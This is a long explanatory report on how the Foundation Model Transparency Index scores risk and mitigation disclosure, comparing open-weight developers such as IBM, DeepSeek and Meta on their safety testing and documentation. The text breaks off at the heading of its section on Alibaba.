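# How transparency assessments treat risk and mitigation disclosure for openly released AI models

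## What does a transparency index measure, and what is an openly released model?

A transparency index measures how much organisations tell the public about what they do. The best-known one in artificial intelligence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). A team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT has published three editions since 2023. The index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build, test and distribute their main model. Some of these questions cover which risks of harm the company considered, how it tested for them and what it did about them.

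A *foundation model* is a large model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that a developer trains on broad data and many others adapt to their own purposes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) notes that European law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for nearly the same thing. Some companies keep their models on their own machines and sell access, while others release them openly online for anyone to download. Questions about risk are hard to apply to openly released models because outsiders can test them without permission, but the developer cannot track what happens to the copies or recall them.

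### From hosted service to open source

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called *weights*. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts its *training data* well. The *training code* is the software that prepares the data and adjusts the weights. A later round of training, called post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and developers add many of their safety measures at this stage. Anyone who has the finished weights and the hardware to run them has a working model, even though the file doesn't contain the training data or code.

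The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, both in the 2025 index, are closed. Users reach them through a *hosted service*, either an app or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests). Every request passes through machines that the company controls or rents, so the company can filter it, log it, ban the sender, or replace the model overnight. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases open models, argues in a critique of the FMTI that people should distinguish the model from the service. A developer makes a model once and can document it in a paper, whereas a hosted service is a full product.

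An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1 or Meta's Llama 4. Someone with a copy can run it offline, inspect it, train it further to change its behavior, and share the result, all without the developer seeing. The developer may also run a hosted service, as DeepSeek does with its phone app and API, but any filters it adds to that service are not included in the download.

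An *open-source AI* release also includes the training code, along with the data or enough information about it for someone else to study, change and rebuild the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, makes this distinction between open weights and open source, though everyday usage is much looser. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required for open-source AI. One fuller release is Apertus, a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code. Apertus also ranked first of 39 models for documentation in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector.

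### Openness and transparency

*Openness* means access to the model itself, including at least its weights. *Transparency* means public access to information about the model and the company behind it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the FMTI team's summary for general readers, uses "open" to describe models and "transparent" to describe companies.

Transparency and open release can occur without each other. Writer, an American company that sells language models to businesses, does not release the weights of its Palmyra X5 model, yet it scored 72 out of 100 in 2025, second only to IBM. It disclosed how much computing the model took and what it cost to build (about 7 to 8 million dollars). Alibaba releases the weights of Qwen 3 and scored 26. Writer earned all nine indicators on computing, while Alibaba earned one. Open-weight developers still score higher than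 closed ones on average, but Wan and colleagues caution that the open-weight group is split, with IBM and AI21 Labs scoring far above DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba.

Thirteen companies are a small sample, but *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied the 24 FMTI indicators for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from its data, to 41 releases with public weights. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 indicators, and the 14 open-source releases met an average of 16.07. The lowest open-source score was higher than the highest open-weight score. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of the gap results from how the groups are defined, because publishing code and data both puts a release in the open-source group and earns it points.

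All of those 14 open-source releases described their data well enough for an outsider to replicate it, yet none earned the point for disclosing which languages the data contains and in what proportions. In principle, anyone could rebuild the corpus and work out the proportions, but until someone does, the public has the release but not this information.

This problem is harder for risk disclosure. An outsider who has the weights can measure how readily a model gives dangerous answers, but testing can't reveal which risks the developer considered before release, what its own tests found, or why it judged the model good enough to release. The public learns these things only if the developer discloses them.

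### How the FMTI arrives at a score

The FMTI is a composite index, which *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) defines as a measure of something complex that is used to score or rank. The FMTI measures transparency, which it divides into 100 *indicators*. Each has a name, a one-line definition, notes on what earns the point, and a sample answer that would earn it. One definition reads, "Are the risks considered when developing the model disclosed?" In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labour, computing), 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and mitigations, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

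Each company answers for one *flagship model*. Companies that took part chose theirs with the FMTI team as of May 2025, based on the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. Whether a company counts as open or closed also depends on its flagship. Google counts as closed because its flagship is Gemini 2.5, even though it publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. The index therefore doesn't cover how Google documents risk for Gemma. Mistral was scored in 2024 for an open-weight model, but moved to the closed group in 2025 when its flagship became the closed Medium 3.

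The team also leaves out developers that are not companies, because nonprofits and universities work differently from firms that seek a profit. That rule is reasonable for an index of corporate conduct, but it excludes Apertus and other fully open releases from public or nonprofit groups from the FMTI. The companies the index counts as "open" all publish weights, but only IBM also publishes the training code.

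For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report answering all 100 indicators: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request. The team itself wrote reports for six others that it thought too important to omit: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined, and one company said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write reports, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official results page.

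To write the six missing reports, team members searched company websites, code repositories, model cards (short documents that describe a model and its limits) and technical papers. A Chinese-speaking author handled material that Alibaba and DeepSeek had not translated into English. An AI agent ran the same search in parallel. For each company, the agent found information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information that people had found on an average of 8. People then checked the agent's findings, many of which looked relevant but were not.

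Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Because most of the scores are zeros, chance alone would produce agreement on more than half the pairs, so the agreement rate is solid but somewhat less impressive than it looks.

Every company then received its provisional scores and had a week to send a first reply. Many of these replies led to long email exchanges and video calls. Companies clarified or changed their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average of 40.69. AI21 Labs gained 19 points in this phase.

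The score partly measures how much work a company put into being scored. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the team wrote, and Wan and colleagues give two explanations. Companies can publish information in a report that the team could not have found by searching, and companies that decline to write one may be more secretive anyway. This matters when comparing open-weight developers, because IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta wrote their own reports while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Companies that write their own reports can still score low, as Meta did with 31.

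Another scoring rule matters for developers who openly release their model weights. Since 2025, a company can earn a point by stating that it does not have the requested information and naming who does. The team introduced this rule for cases such as rented data centres, where only the owner knows the electricity use.

A zero means that the scorers found no sufficient disclosure, but the company may still have followed the practice. Islam and Zaman state this caveat about their own scores, as does *Silent Updates* (2026), another scorecard of AI providers' public disclosure. Conversely, a company earns the point for listing its risks however alarming they are. A few indicators reward conduct more than disclosure. One of them is for releasing the model's weights, so open-weight developers earn that point automatically.

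### Three editions

The index began in October 2023. Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that the companies building foundation models were becoming less transparent. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) describes the second edition, which kept the same 100 indicators but had the companies write reports. Average scores jumped, largely because the companies' reports included information they had never published before.

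| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The FMTI team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the team for six others |

The fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret because the companies' disclosures, the indicators and the set of companies all changed. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025, and some had clearly stopped publishing certain information. Meta, for example, released no technical report for Llama 4. But only 9 of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged, 55 were new, and several of the revised ones were harder to meet. The team also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which all scored in the bottom half.

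No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Researchers, including Islam and Zaman, were still using the 2025 edition that autumn.

### Who wants risks and mitigations disclosed

A company that builds a product on another developer's model takes on that model's risks, so it can use a detailed risk evaluation. Wan and colleagues offer this as one reason why developers that sell to businesses score much better than those that sell to consumers. A firm that downloads open weights presumably needs such an evaluation even more, because it runs the model without the original developer's filters and has to work out which protections are in the weights and which it must add.

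Outside researchers use the same disclosures to decide what to test. If a developer publishes its risk taxonomy, the list of risks it considered, researchers can run their own assessments against that list or point out what is missing. If the developer also states which risk each mitigation addresses, they can check whether the mitigation works. Without that information, it is hard even to tell why the developer added a given mitigation.

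The European Union and California both have laws that require some transparency about the risks of the most advanced models. The first FMTI informed the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. There is a case for legal requirements because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose risks. Good capability results help to sell a model. A published account of its dangers may be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and Wan and colleagues suspect that this is why companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely reported results on responsible-AI benchmarks, even as documented incidents increased.

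Current transparency practice serves the general public worst. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 who work on AI policy. Among the builders, 53% thought that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policy group and 28% of the users. The sample came from an online recruitment platform and the researchers' own contacts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between users and the other two groups is wide. All three groups mostly wanted the same things from transparency, namely accuracy and privacy, but they largely get documentation that technical people have written for one another.

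## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index score risks and mitigations?

Five of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition deal directly with a model's risks, and another five with the developer's mitigations. Each indicator's one-line definition leaves a lot open, and the longer scoring notes give the rules for deciding a score. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* contains those notes in full, next to IBM's answers and the scorers' reasons. IBM earned points on nine of these ten indicators, so its report also shows how much detail the scorers accept as enough.

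### The five risk indicators

A developer earns the point for its risk taxonomy by publishing a complete list of the risks it considered while developing the model. A risk is any undesirable outcome of using the model, including outcomes caused by its unreliability or inability to do something. The list has no minimum length or required categories. The FMTI team's sample answer has five entries: misinformation, harassment, cybersecurity, bioweapons design and the exposure of personal information. A developer that considered only two risks could apparently earn the point by listing those two, and nobody outside the company can check that a list is complete. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that developers' lists may be narrower than those of researchers, policymakers or civil society.

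To earn the risk evaluation point, a developer must test the model before release and publish the results at release. The results must be numerical and need to cover only a majority of the risks on the developer's own list. The sample answer uses HarmBench, a public test of how often a model complies with harmful requests, and reports average attack success rates of 0.02 for misinformation and 0.12 for bioweapons design. Rates of 0.9 would earn the same point. The majority rule makes the point harder to earn for developers with more thorough lists, since a developer that lists five risks needs results for three, while one that lists twenty needs results for eleven.

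To earn the external reproducibility point, a developer must publish code and prompts that let outsiders repeat all of its risk evaluations. The published code can differ from what the company runs internally, but it must have an open-source licence. Wan and colleagues justify the emphasis on code with research showing that seemingly minor details of a test's implementation can change the results a lot. An outsider who has the code can rerun the test on exactly the same open-weight model years later, whereas the developer of a closed model may have replaced it by then.

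Two indicators with similar names cover outside testers. One of them, *Pre-deployment risk evaluation*, concerns independent organisations that tested the model before release. The developer has to name them, disclose any payments and describe the terms of the work, such as who decides whether to publish the findings. The developer can leave out terms covered by a nondisclosure agreement as long as it names every organisation. In the sample answer, the evaluation group METR tests a model without payment and controls what it publishes, although the developer reviews the results first.

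IBM's answer describes a weaker arrangement. It paid two security companies, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to *red-team* some of its Granite models before release, which means attacking them to find failures. Both companies gave their results directly to IBM. IBM also gave two public leaderboards early access to its models, and it can decide whether to publish those results after seeing them. The answer is candid and earned the point, but the public doesn't learn what the testers found.

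*External risk evaluation* covers everyone the developer contracts to assess risks, at any stage and whether or not they are independent. The developer should report how many contractors of each type it uses, such as companies, nonprofits, government bodies and individual researchers. IBM named its two contractors instead, and the scorers accepted this because readers could work out the counts from the names.

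### The five mitigation indicators

Four of the mitigation indicators cover only what a developer does in post-training. The index covers filters on a hosted service and the removal of harmful text from the training data elsewhere. This boundary is fairly sensible for an open-weight model, because the download includes the effects of post-training but not the hosted filters.

The mitigation taxonomy is a complete list of the post-training measures a developer uses to reduce risks. IBM answered in one sentence that it deals with safety risks through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. IBM did not describe the examples or say how many there were, and the scorers did not require it to.

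The developer earns another point for mapping its mitigations to its risk taxonomy by naming the main risk each one addresses. In the sample answer, the developer uses supervised fine-tuning for following instructions in general. It uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's judgements of its answers, to make it less likely to help with cybercrime, bioweapons and a few other harms. IBM earned the point by mapping its single mitigation to all seven risks on its list, but an outside tester can't tell from this which risks IBM worked on hardest.

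For mitigation efficacy, the developer publishes risk results from before and after mitigation. In the sample answer, the attack success rate falls from 0.62 to 0.12 on bioweapons design and from 0.80 to 0.02 on misinformation. The pre-mitigation results are especially useful for an open-weight model because someone who has the weights can try to train the safety behavior away, and these results give a rough idea of the model's risk if they succeed.

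A further point is for code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the before-and-after comparison. No company earned it in 2025.

The last of the ten indicators covers theft of the weights. To meet it, a developer must describe specific steps to stop outsiders or its own staff from copying or leaking them, such as encrypting the files, auditing staff access, or watching for users who try to reconstruct the weights through repeated queries. Companies sometimes object that describing security measures weakens them. Wan and colleagues think the level of detail they require does little or no harm to security, and note that Anthropic and Google both met it, even though both cite security when they withhold other information. IBM reported access controls on its supercomputer and storage until release, and none afterwards, because by then anyone can download the model.

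### Earning points for doing nothing

Developers can earn seven of these ten points by stating that they did not do what the indicator asks about. A developer gets both points on outside testers if it discloses that no independent organisation tested the model before release and that it has no contracts for risk evaluation. If it states that it does not mitigate risk at all, it gets the four points for mitigation taxonomy, mapping, efficacy and reproducibility. It gets the seventh point if it states that it has no protection against theft. Only the three points for listing risks, measuring them and publishing the test code require the developer to have done some work.

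No company seems to have disclosed in 2025 that it did not mitigate risk, since that statement would have earned the reproducibility point, which no company received. The rule is still defensible for a transparency index, because a business choosing a model learns something important from a plain admission that the developer took no safety measures, and withholding the point would encourage companies to stay vague. But the points reward developers for saying what they did, whether or not they did enough, so one developer's model may be much more dangerous than another's with the same score on these indicators.

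The exact wording of these exceptions also matters. A developer can earn the efficacy point by reporting that it does not mitigate risk "in this way", but the exception for reproducible mitigation tests requires it to report that it does not mitigate risk at all. IBM gave the same answer, word for word, to both questions and received the efficacy point but not the other. It explained that it had not measured risk before mitigation because the model at that stage is a *base model*, which has not yet learned to follow instructions and does not suit standard safety tests.

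The efficacy decision is hard to defend. IBM had already said that it mitigates risk through supervised fine-tuning, so the exception for developers that do not mitigate in this way doesn't seem to apply. IBM had not measured the effect. Wan and colleagues nevertheless count IBM as one of three companies that disclose evaluations of how well their mitigations work. IBM's transparency report contains no such evaluation, so at most two companies disclose one.

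### IBM's scores on the AttaQ test

IBM's risk evaluation is a good example of what these rules produce. Its source is AttaQ, a set of questions designed to draw harmful answers out of a language model. *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the test, and IBM lists it among its own contributions to open evaluation. Higher scores are better. IBM published one for each of seven categories of harm:

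| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Deception | 0.87 |
| Harmful information | 0.86 |
| Violence | 0.86 |
| Explicit content | 0.85 |
| Discrimination | 0.85 |
| Substance abuse | 0.84 |
| Leaks of personal information | 0.81 |

These figures satisfy the risk evaluation indicator, and the same test supports several other points. IBM's risk taxonomy consists of exactly these seven categories. IBM earned the point for external reproducibility by linking to the AttaQ questions, which come with a short piece of code. It is unclear whether IBM decided which risks mattered and then found a test that covered them, or took the list from the test. The list does not include cyberattacks or weapons by name, although the FMTI team's sample answer includes both.

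The scores are for Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, but the index scored Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship model. IBM updated the model three times between the two versions, and one update added a mode in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. The safety results may well be similar for the newer model, but the report gives no category scores for it. The report's capability results include a single AttaQ figure of 8.15, without a scale, which is hard to reconcile with scores between 0.81 and 0.87.

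IBM also doesn't explain what a score of 0.85 means, beyond saying that a high score is good. The original paper, *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, used a *preference model*, a second model that rates answers, so 0.85 may not mean that Granite answered 85% of the questions safely. The paper cautions that these ratings reflect more than harmlessness, because the preference model also learned from data about helpfulness and other qualities. If IBM scored Granite the same way, an answer might gain marks for being polite and useful, regardless of whether it was safe.

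The questions are all in English, although IBM kept text in twelve languages for training. Many belong to several categories of harm, so the small differences between IBM's category scores probably don't mean much. The question set may leave out the most severe crimes. The figures are for the model as IBM released it, but the people most likely to misuse an open-weight model can retrain it first.

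Still, IBM disclosed more here than any other company in the index, and outsiders can address several of these gaps. Anyone can download Granite 3.3 and the AttaQ questions, run the test on the right model, and read the answers instead of relying on a score. IBM's disclosure is a much better starting point for this than a general assurance that the model is safe.

### Related indicators elsewhere in the index

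Eleven other indicators concern risk, but the FMTI team placed them outside the risk and mitigation groups, in the groups on release, downstream mitigations, monitoring and acceptable use.

*Risk thresholds* are the levels of risk at which a developer would delay, change or cancel a release. A developer earns the point by explaining which harms it scores, roughly how it calculates the score, and what result triggers action, or by disclosing that it has no thresholds. IBM holds back a model that averages below 0.8 across the seven AttaQ categories, and the model it reported on averages about 0.85. Because the rule uses an average, a model can pass with a low score in one category. IBM's model would still pass if its score for leaks of personal information fell from 0.81 to 0.47 and the others stayed the same. A threshold matters more for open weights than for a hosted service, because the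 developer cannot take the weights back after release.

*Release stages* cover the path from internal testing to general availability. IBM said that its staff test and red-team early versions, that it then runs final evaluations, and that it gives launch partners the weights about a week before the public release.

The five indicators on downstream mitigations cover protections outside the model: safeguards in the developer's own products, tools or advice for outside developers, extra measures for business customers, ways to detect machine-generated content, and documentation on responsible use. IBM's main entry is Granite Guardian, a separate model that checks prompts and responses for harmful content and for attempts to get around safeguards. IBM released it openly, so people who run Granite on their own machines can add it, but they don't have to. IBM said it has no mechanism for detecting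 machine-generated content, and it earned that point too.

Two more indicators cover security incidents and misuse incidents. A security incident is an attack that affects the model or its service, such as a data breach, and a misuse incident is the use of the model to cause harm, such as in a disinformation campaign. Under the scoring notes, a developer needs only a policy that explains how to report an incident, how quickly the company will respond, and when or whether it will publish the outcome. The one-line definitions are misleading here because they suggest that the developer must disclose the incidents themselves. IBM's misuse policy explicitly covers its openly released models and sets a target of responding within about 48 hours. However, it applies only to misuse that leads to "material" harm, IBM's executives decide what is material, and publication is optional.

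The last two points concern enforcement of the *acceptable use policy*, the developer's rules on what people may do with the model. The first is for describing how the developer detects and responds to violations, and a sentence reserving the right to close accounts is not enough. The second is for publishing statistics, such as the number of violations and the action taken. A developer that says it does not enforce its policy earns both. IBM earned the first with a brief answer that mentions self-reporting of high-risk activity and suspension after one or more violations, but lost the second because it publishes no figures. Its enforcement concerns customers of its hosted service, watsonx, whereas the downloadable Granite models have the Apache 2.0 licence, under which IBM places no restrictions on use.

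### What changed in 2025

The 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) had 17 indicators related to risks and mitigations, in four groups: three on limitations (things the model cannot do), seven on risks, five on mitigations, and two on trustworthiness (qualities such as reliability and robustness). In 2025 the FMTI team merged limitations and trustworthiness into the risk group and rewrote most of the rules.

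| Subject | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Describing risks | A clear description of several risks, from both ordinary and malicious use | A complete list of the risks considered |
| Measuring risks | Separate points for unintentional harm and malicious use | One point, for results on most of the listed risks |
| Repeating the tests | Public data or a good description; standard tests count automatically | Open-source code and prompts |
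| Outside testers | Published results from an independent evaluation | Names, terms and payments |
| Effect of mitigations | Measurements of how several mitigations perform | Risk results before and after mitigation |
| Examples for the public | Points for showing limitations, risks and mitigations in plain terms | No points |

Wan and colleagues explain that developers describe risks so differently that they let each one supply its own taxonomy and judged its tests against that. As a result, the score no longer separates unintentional harm, which under the old rules included bias and toxic language, from malicious use, which included fraud, cyberattacks and weapons design. Under those rules, a company that tested only for bias would visibly miss the malicious-use point. Now it can earn the single evaluation point as long as bias and similar problems make up most of its taxonomy. This makes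 the score less useful for judging open-weight models, whose developers cannot see or block malicious users.

The team also made several rules stricter because companies had been earning points for useless disclosures. The clearest example is reproducibility. Stanford CRFM's *IBM*, the company's scoring sheet from the 2024 edition, shows that IBM earned a reproducibility point for using TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The scorers presumed that a standard benchmark was reproducible, so IBM did not have to publish its own code or prompts. The 2025 rule would have required IBM to provide or link to both.

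The new rule on outside testing is looser in one respect, because it doesn't require public results. In 2024 a developer needed an independent evaluation with public results, and IBM received no point. In 2025 IBM received a point for its arrangement with the two security companies, whose results are private. The new rule does cover payments and conditions that the old one ignored, which helps readers judge how independent a test was, but the results themselves would be more useful.

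Two other changes removed points. In the earlier editions, a developer earned one point if outsiders could test the model's limitations and another if they could test its mitigations, even if nobody had done so. An open-weight release with no restrictions on testing was enough to earn the limitations point. The FMTI team also dropped the points for demonstrations, which were examples that a person without technical training could understand, leaving indicators that are mostly for people who can read a benchmark score. IBM had earned none of the demonstration points in 2024. It submitted examples of its model's risks, but the scorers objected that they showed the model refusing requests rather than any risks.

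IBM's record on mitigation efficacy shows that a score does not always reflect what a company has disclosed. In 2024, IBM published test results for two versions of its model, with and without safety training, and earned the points for evaluating its mitigations and making the evaluation reproducible. This comparison also addressed the difficulty of testing a base model, because both versions could follow instructions. In 2025, IBM published no comparison but still earned the efficacy point, and its overall score rose from 64 to 95.

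## How do open-weight developers score on risks and mitigations?

In 2025, developers of open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than developers of closed ones for disclosing risks, but lower for disclosing mitigations. Scores on both varied widely among open-weight developers. IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells its models to other businesses, together earned 15 of 20 possible points on these topics, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba together earned 3 of 30.

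### Scores for the five open-weight flagships

Wan and colleagues publish each company's score on groups of related indicators. The risk and mitigation groups below have five indicators each, so each point is worth 20% of a group's score.

| Developer | Flagship model | Risks | Model mitigations | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 100% | 80% | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 60% | 60% | 66 |
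| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 20% | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 20% | 0% | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 0% | 0% | 26 |

The paper gives Meta's total as 28 in one place, but a total of 31 fits the 29-point fall that Stanford CRFM reports on the official results page.

The group averages follow from the same published scores:

- Risks, open: (100 + 60 + 20 + 20 + 0) ÷ 5 = 40%
- Risks, closed: (60 + 60 + 40 + 40 + 20 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 8 = 27.5%
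- Mitigations, open: (80 + 60 + 20 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 32%
- Mitigations, closed: (80 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 40 + 20 + 0 + 0) ÷ 8 = 40%

Without IBM and AI21 Labs, the open developers' average scores fall to about 13% on risks and 7% on mitigations. The open group leads on risks only because of IBM, since the other four open developers average 25%. The median open developer scored 20% on both topics, below the closed developers' medians of 30% on risks and 40% on mitigations.

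Wan and colleagues name the companies that earned most of these points, and the rest follow by elimination from each company's score.

| Indicator | Open developers that earned it (of 5) | Closed developers that earned it (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy | IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta | 5 |
| Risk evaluation | IBM, AI21 Labs | 2 |
| Reproducible risk evaluation | IBM | 0 |
| Independent testers before release | IBM | 1 |
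| Contracted risk evaluators | IBM, AI21 Labs | 3 |
| Mitigation taxonomy | IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek | 5 |
| Mitigations mapped to risks | IBM, AI21 Labs | 3 |
| Mitigation efficacy | IBM | 2 |
| Reproducible mitigation tests | None | 0 |
| Protection against theft of the weights | IBM, AI21 Labs | 6 |

Open developers do fairly well on the basic risk disclosures. Four of the five listed their risks. Two published test results, compared with two of the eight closed developers. Open developers score lower than closed ones on mitigations, but much of the gap comes from the indicator on theft. Without it, both groups score around 30%, which is still low. IBM earned the only open-weight point for efficacy, although it did not measure what its mitigations achieve.

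All five open developers published capability results, but three published no risk results that the scorers accepted. The same staff and hardware could presumably have run both kinds of test.

### Why open developers still lead the index overall

Across all 100 indicators, the five open developers average 50 points and the eight closed ones about 35. Wan and colleagues report that the open group leads in all three of the index's broad domains (inputs, the model and its use). Only 5 of the 100 indicators cover mitigations, so a group can lead overall and still trail on mitigations.

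The 30 indicators on the model itself show where the lead comes from. These are average points per company, worked out from the published percentages:

| Group of indicators | Available | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model information | 4 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Model access | 4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Capabilities | 4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Release | 8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Risks | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
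| Total | 30 | 17.4 | 11.5 |

Nearly half of open developers' lead in this domain comes from model information, such as the model's size and how its parts are connected. A developer that publishes weights can hardly avoid disclosing some of this. DeepSeek, for example, earned the point for a detailed description of its architecture with a configuration file it released alongside R1. Releasing weights doesn't disclose mitigations in the same way, so the developer has to decide to write a list of them.

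Most of the open developers' remaining lead comes from the indicators on data, computing and other inputs. The published figures give less support to their claimed lead on what happens after release. These figures cover 33 of the 36 indicators in that domain, on which closed developers average 16.4 points and open developers 15.8. The other three indicators concern accountability, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers. To come out ahead in the domain, the open group would need about half of all the points awarded on those three, which looks unlikely given the companies' totals.

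The open group also scores lower on the parts of that domain most closely related to risk. It averages 64% for protections outside the model, such as filters and advice for outside developers, compared with 82.5% for the closed group. It averages 40% on monitoring after release, compared with 45%, and 64% on acceptable use policies, compared with 72.5%. We would expect some of this gap because these companies give their models away, but a developer can publish safety tools and advice for a model even if it doesn't host the model itself.

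### What DeepSeek discloses

DeepSeek earned its risk point with a web page that divides risks into limitations of the technology and misuse. The page names hallucination (confident false statements) as a limitation and lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, and bias and discrimination under misuse. The misuse list does not include cyberattacks or biological weapons. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also quotes long passages from DeepSeek's terms of use, which forbid users to promote violence or seek instructions for crimes. These terms bind people who use DeepSeek's service, but readers can learn little from them about what DeepSeek examined when it built the model.

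DeepSeek earned its mitigation point by describing a late stage of reinforcement learning that rewards harmless answers. The training also covers the model's visible reasoning, which matters because a reasoning model can reveal dangerous information there before it refuses. DeepSeek didn't specify which risks this training addresses, so it didn't earn the point for mapping mitigations to risks. The report records no disclosure about outside testers, risk thresholds or protection of the weights.

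DeepSeek said it filters hate speech, pornography and violence out of its raw training data. That helped it earn points for explaining how it processes data, but it didn't count towards the mitigation group, which covers only post-training. DeepSeek's 20% score therefore slightly understates what it has said about reducing harm.

### DeepSeek's later safety results

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed paper about it in *Nature* that September. The paper's supplement contains a safety report with results from public and in-house tests, including tests in several languages and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. DeepSeek judged the model's own safety to be moderate, roughly level with an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It judged safety to be better when the model was combined with a separate risk control system, which the download does not include.

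DeepSeek's zero for risk evaluation is correct under the rule, because the point requires results at release and a supplement published eight months later would not qualify. But the scorers gave a different, incorrect reason, writing that DeepSeek had provided no information about risk evaluations. They cited the same supplement elsewhere in their report, for R1's synthetic training data and its training cost. They may have overlooked the safety results or applied the timing rule without mentioning it.

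The scorers seem to have been less strict about timing for IBM. They accepted safety scores for Granite 3.0 as a risk evaluation of Granite 3.3, and did not mention the scores' publication date in their justification for awarding the point.

There is a good argument for the timing rule with open weights, because people need the results before copies spread. But late results are still much better than none, because people go on downloading and adapting a model for years. If the FMTI team had accepted the supplement, DeepSeek's risk score would have risen from 20% to 40%, and the average for open-weight developers from 40% to 44%.

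### Meta and the missing Llama 4 report

Meta named three critical risks for Llama 4: help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; harm to children; and cyberattacks. The list is shorter than DeepSeek's but covers more severe dangers. Meta also described its testing in some detail. For cyberattacks, it identified the abilities an attacker would need from the model, then built challenges to test Llama 4 and comparable models for those abilities.

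Meta published almost none of the results of its risk evaluations for Llama 4. It concluded that the model would not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but gave no figures. On chemical and biological weapons, it said experts had designed tests of whether the model would help an attacker, but did not report what they found. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta a zero for risk evaluation because the company described its process for assessing risk but withheld the outcome.

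Meta scored zero on mitigations partly because of how the scorers categorized its safeguards. The company said it used "a range of techniques" in post-training, including the right level of safety data at each stage, which the scorers reasonably found too vague. Meta also pointed to Llama Guard 4, a separate model that checks prompts and answers for 14 kinds of harm. The scorers counted this under protections outside the model, a separate category in which Meta scored 80%. A business that downloads Llama 4 can therefore find a filter to use with it, but can't learn much about how the model was trained for safety.

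Meta did connect a mitigation to a risk in one case. Its model card says that experts assess the model for child safety problems and that their findings inform further training. This is more specific than anything in Meta's answer to the mitigation question, but it covers only one of the three risks, so it would not be a complete list.

For earlier models, Meta published long technical reports that outside researchers could search for such details. The Llama 2 report, for example, listed the categories of harmful requests Meta considered, from terrorism and human trafficking to unqualified medical advice. Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4 in any form. Stanford HAI notes that Google's delay in publishing its Gemini 2.5 technical report drew scrutiny from British lawmakers. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

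None seems to have appeared since. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) appears to be an outside summary of what Meta had already made public, although its title is much like that of Meta's Llama 3 report. It refers to Meta in the third person and lists the published versions of the models.

Meta's answer to a different question shows how an open-weight developer may come to see disclosure as unnecessary. For that question, a developer earns a point on the index by disclosing the time and computing power its model needs to perform a specified task. Meta replied that any developer could measure this because the weights are public, and it received no point. The reply has some merit for running speed, which a user can measure in an afternoon, but it would be a poor answer on weapons risk, because a proper test needs specialists and sometimes information that is dangerous to share.

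### Alibaba's zero

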